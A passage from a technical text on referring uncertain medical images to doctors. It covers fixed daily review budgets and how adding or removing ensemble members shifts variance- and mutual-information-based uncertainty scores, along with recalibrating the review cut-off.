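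A fixed review budget avoids the problem of a moving cut-off. Instead of referring every image above a certain score, the system sends doctors the most uncertain 5% of each day's images, so a clinic with 200 images a day always reviews 10. The workload no longer depends on the scale of the scores, but three difficulties remain:

- The system has to wait for the whole batch, which is unsuitable for urgent cases. It can instead compare each new image with the last 1,000 scores.
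- If a new scanner doubles the number of errors, the budget doesn't grow. The hospital still has to monitor the scores and check samples of accepted images.
- On a day with only easy cases, doctors still read 10 of them.

Ranking quality matters more when review capacity is fixed, as in Bernardino and Aparicio's simulated review queues, because each correctly classified case near the top of the list pushes an error further down.

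### Changing the number of members

If a hospital removes members from an ensemble to save computing time, or adds some to improve accuracy, the distribution of the uncertainty scores changes, so the old cut-off no longer refers the same share of cases for review.

The sample variance of the members' outputs has the same expected value for any number of members, but it is noisier with fewer. If the outputs for each image are normally distributed and the true variance is the same for every image, the images differ in sample variance only by chance. In that case, a cut-off that refers 5% of images with five members refers 9.3% with three and 1.1% with ten. Real images differ in their true variance, so the change would usually be smaller.

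Mutual information also rises on average with ensemble size, because the average of a few members lies closer to those members than the average of an infinitely large ensemble would. When the differences between members are small, an ensemble of $M$ members gives about $(M-1)/M$ of the value for an infinite one. Going from three members to ten therefore raises the typical score by about 35% on the same images.

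Mean-based scores change less predictably when an ensemble's members change. Adding members reduces the random scatter of the average, and if the new members are better or worse than the old ones, it also shifts the average toward or away from the threshold. Replacing a member can shift the average even when the number of members stays the same.

The hospital can reset the cut-off by running the new ensemble on the same recent images and taking the same percentile of the new scores. This restores the previous review workload without new labels. The ensemble's errors may also have changed, so the hospital still has to check accepted images against labels.
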